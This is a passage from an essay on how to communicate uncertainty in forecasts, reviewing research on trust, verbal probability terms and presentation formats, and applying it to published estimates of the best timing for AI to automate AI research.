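*Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* advises scientists to identify the uncertainties most relevant to the decision, because a long report of every possible uncertainty doesn't necessarily help policy makers. In Taylor and MacAskill's estimate, the most relevant uncertainties are in the inputs for values and reflection. *Cost-effectiveness decision modelling in social care* recommends giving both the probability that a decision is wrong and the impact of being wrong. Both are necessary because a 40% chance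 of picking the worse option hardly matters if the two options are nearly equal.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Scientists and officials often fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Across this and two similar topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 was not statistically significant.

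The table pools all four experiments. It gives the change in trust, compared with stating no uncertainty, in standard deviations.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The word "estimated" had no effect on how uncertain people thought a number was, so it doesn't work as a warning. In the third experiment, a range beside a central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range alone did. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. An author who wants readers to know that a range is wide enough to reverse the conclusion should therefore say so.

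The researchers then tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of people in their seventies with Covid-19 who needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% to the central figure of 17% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while describing the uncertainty in a sentence without numbers lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly reduced trust in the source. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read either a current estimate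 of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. Adding a wide range of 371 to 1,081 to the forecast of 591 did not reduce trust.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider et al., 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. However, only seven of the studies were free of major methodological problems, and most used invented situations with no real communicator. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes an exception, a Norwegian trial in which a margin of error combined with plain language made health information seem less trustworthy, though the effect was much smaller in an American trial.

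The type of uncertainty may also affect credibility. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it. Publishing conflicting estimates may therefore reduce credibility a little, but hiding the conflict would mislead readers about how much anyone knows.

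For AI timelines, the most relevant benefit of admitting uncertainty may come when forecasts change. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an experiment with 800 people that used an invented health authority's statement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. After the finding changed, the authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. AI forecasters face the same problem, having moved their dates later and then earlier again within a year.

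The main gap in this evidence is that Kerr and van der Bles used ranges from official statistics and scientific models. People may react differently to a range that someone has guessed for the value of the next billion years.

### Why probability words need numbers

Forethought ranks 2035 first but warns that a slightly different model "could easily" have put the shortest timeline ahead. One reader may take "could easily" to mean a 10% chance and another a 45% chance.

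Common probability words have no agreed meaning. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Among people who use avalanche forecasts, interpretations of "very likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. American intelligence agencies use 55–80%.

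Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what numerical ranges the probability words meant. Without definitions, participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap to only 39%, and fewer than half of the participants opened it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised it to 66%. Writing "likely (about 75%)" is therefore clearer than writing "likely" and defining it in a glossary.

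Some organisations avoid numbers because they can make a judgment look more rigorous than it is. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put rough odds such as "1/10" beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Analysts resisted at first for the same reason, but got used to it. Rough odds would suit most estimates of the future, since they are clearer than words and don't imply precision to the nearest percentage point.

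### Four formats in use

Forethought prints Taylor's and MacAskill's inputs in adjacent columns, next to their reasons, so readers can see that the two agree on the best date but disagree about the value of the future by a factor of about four. Readers can also check the arithmetic. According to the note's main text, the future is 55–90% more valuable with AI in 2035 than in 2045. Recalculating from the inputs gives 62–75%, so multiplication errors account for much of the width of the published range.

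The columns don't show how unsure each author is. The true value could easily lie outside the range that the two point estimates seem to mark, especially since the authors used the same list of factors. Forethought also puts "30–50%" in the main text but only warns at the end of the appendix that the ranking could have been different, so someone who quotes the main text will probably miss the warning.

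Bostrom reports his results in grids. The simplest has initial levels of risk along one axis and rates of safety progress along the other, and each cell gives the best delay. This works well when readers disagree about two inputs, because they can look up their own combination. But every cell takes up the same space, however improbable it is, and Bostrom acknowledges that some of his values may be unrealistically extreme. When he recommends a strategy for "many parameter settings", he is describing how often it appears among the settings he tried, not the probability that it is right. The grid also doesn't show how much is lost by choosing a date slightly too early or late. In his main example, that loss is small.

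Jones gives the distribution of results from 10 million simulations. His average optimal spending of 8.1% of GDP would be misleading alone, because the best choice was to spend nothing in 33.1% of the simulations. In the rest, the average was about 12%. With so many simulations, the sampling error in the 33.1% is typically less than 0.02 percentage points. But raising the maximum extinction risk from 2% to 10% lowers that share to 12.8%, a change more than a thousand times as large. The number of simulations is therefore almost no guide to the result's accuracy. Simulations also can't reveal mistakes in the model itself, such as the mismatched units in Jones's model, which affected every run.

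One of Gan's tables separates the judgments taken from the AI Futures Project from Gan's own illustrative values and the values fitted to match them. Gan also reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately. This lets readers apply their own priorities, but to choose a policy they still need an exchange rate between the two, which Gan doesn't give. At the assumed productivity of safety research, for example, learning for 12 months instead of 7.5 lowers five-year service value by 8.9 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 6. The longer policy is better for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.5 points of service value to avoid each point of risk. Publishing this break-even rate would help readers choose without imposing Gan's values on them.

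### Digits, ratios and logarithms

MacAskill gives most of his inputs to a tenth of a percentage point, even for reflection and aggregation, where he is particularly unsure. Such precise numbers may come from multiplying rounder guesses, and keeping the digits helps readers reproduce the result. Rounding the inputs tests whether a conclusion depends on the extra digits. If we round MacAskill's inputs for values and reflection to the nearest five percentage points, 2035 still ranks first, but 2045 moves from 4% behind 2027 to 11% ahead of it, so his figures don't support any ranking of those two dates.

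Ratios and absolute values can also rank estimates differently. As a ratio, MacAskill's published advantage for 2035 over 2027 is larger than Taylor's, at 54% against 29%. But as a share of the best achievable future, Taylor's gain is larger, at 0.06 against 0.024. Authors should publish both, because readers need the ratio to choose between working on 2027 and working on 2035, and the absolute values to compare either with a project unrelated to AI timelines.

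A logarithmic scale suits ranges of ratios, because "half as valuable" and "twice as valuable" are equally far from no difference on it. It can mislead when the absolute amounts matter. Gan plots the monthly danger at full speed on such a scale. The danger rises from 0.0047 to the ceiling of 0.0492 in about 13 months, then to 1.20 in the last five. The first part takes up 42% of the total rise on the graph. On an ordinary scale it would take up only 4%, and readers would see at once that nearly all the danger comes at the end.

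In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski criticises policy analysts for expressing certainty about predictions that depend on unsupported assumptions. One practice he identifies is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make confident but contradictory predictions. In a later paper, he points out that weaker assumptions typically give bounds instead of a single number, and that many researchers still prefer the single number.

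The "30–50%" can be read as a bound only under a strong assumption. If the true ratio between 2035 and 2027 lies between Taylor's and MacAskill's for every factor, the 2035 future is 30–57% more valuable than the 2027 future. Suppose instead that their ratios for concentration of power, values and reflection could each be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2 in either direction. The 2035 future could then be anything from 24% less valuable to 2.7 times as valuable. This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but it doesn't determine which date is better.

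### Rewriting "30–50% more valuable"

A better statement should include a central estimate, a range and a chance of reversal. Averaging the logarithms of Taylor's and MacAskill's recalculated ratios gives a central estimate of 43%. The rest of the table is based on equal weights for the two authors and the earlier assumption of an error of 0.2 in each factor's log ratio.

| 2035 compared with 2027 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
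|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 43% more valuable | 43% more valuable |
| 90% range | 0.73 to 2.8 times as valuable | 0.5 to 4.1 times as valuable |
| Chance that 2027 is better | 19% | 29% |
| Average shortfall of 2035 in those cases | 19% | 30% |

The second column is more realistic, since errors in different factors are probably correlated. The error of 0.2 is itself a judgment, so the results need rounding.

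The statement should also give the main assumption, that futures falling short of near-best are worth nothing, and show how much 2035's advantage shrinks without it. The full statement could then read:

> Two researchers' guesses suggest that, without an AI takeover, the long-run future would be about 40% more valuable if AI automated all AI research by the end of 2035 rather than 2027. The 90% range runs from half as valuable to four times as valuable, and there is about a 30% chance that 2027 would be better. These figures depend on counting any future that isn't near-best as worthless. If such futures were worth a tenth of the best one, the central estimate would fall from 40% to below 20%.

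A shorter version for a headline or summary could be "about 40% more valuable in 2035 than in 2027 (90% range: half to four times as valuable), with a 30% chance that 2027 is better".
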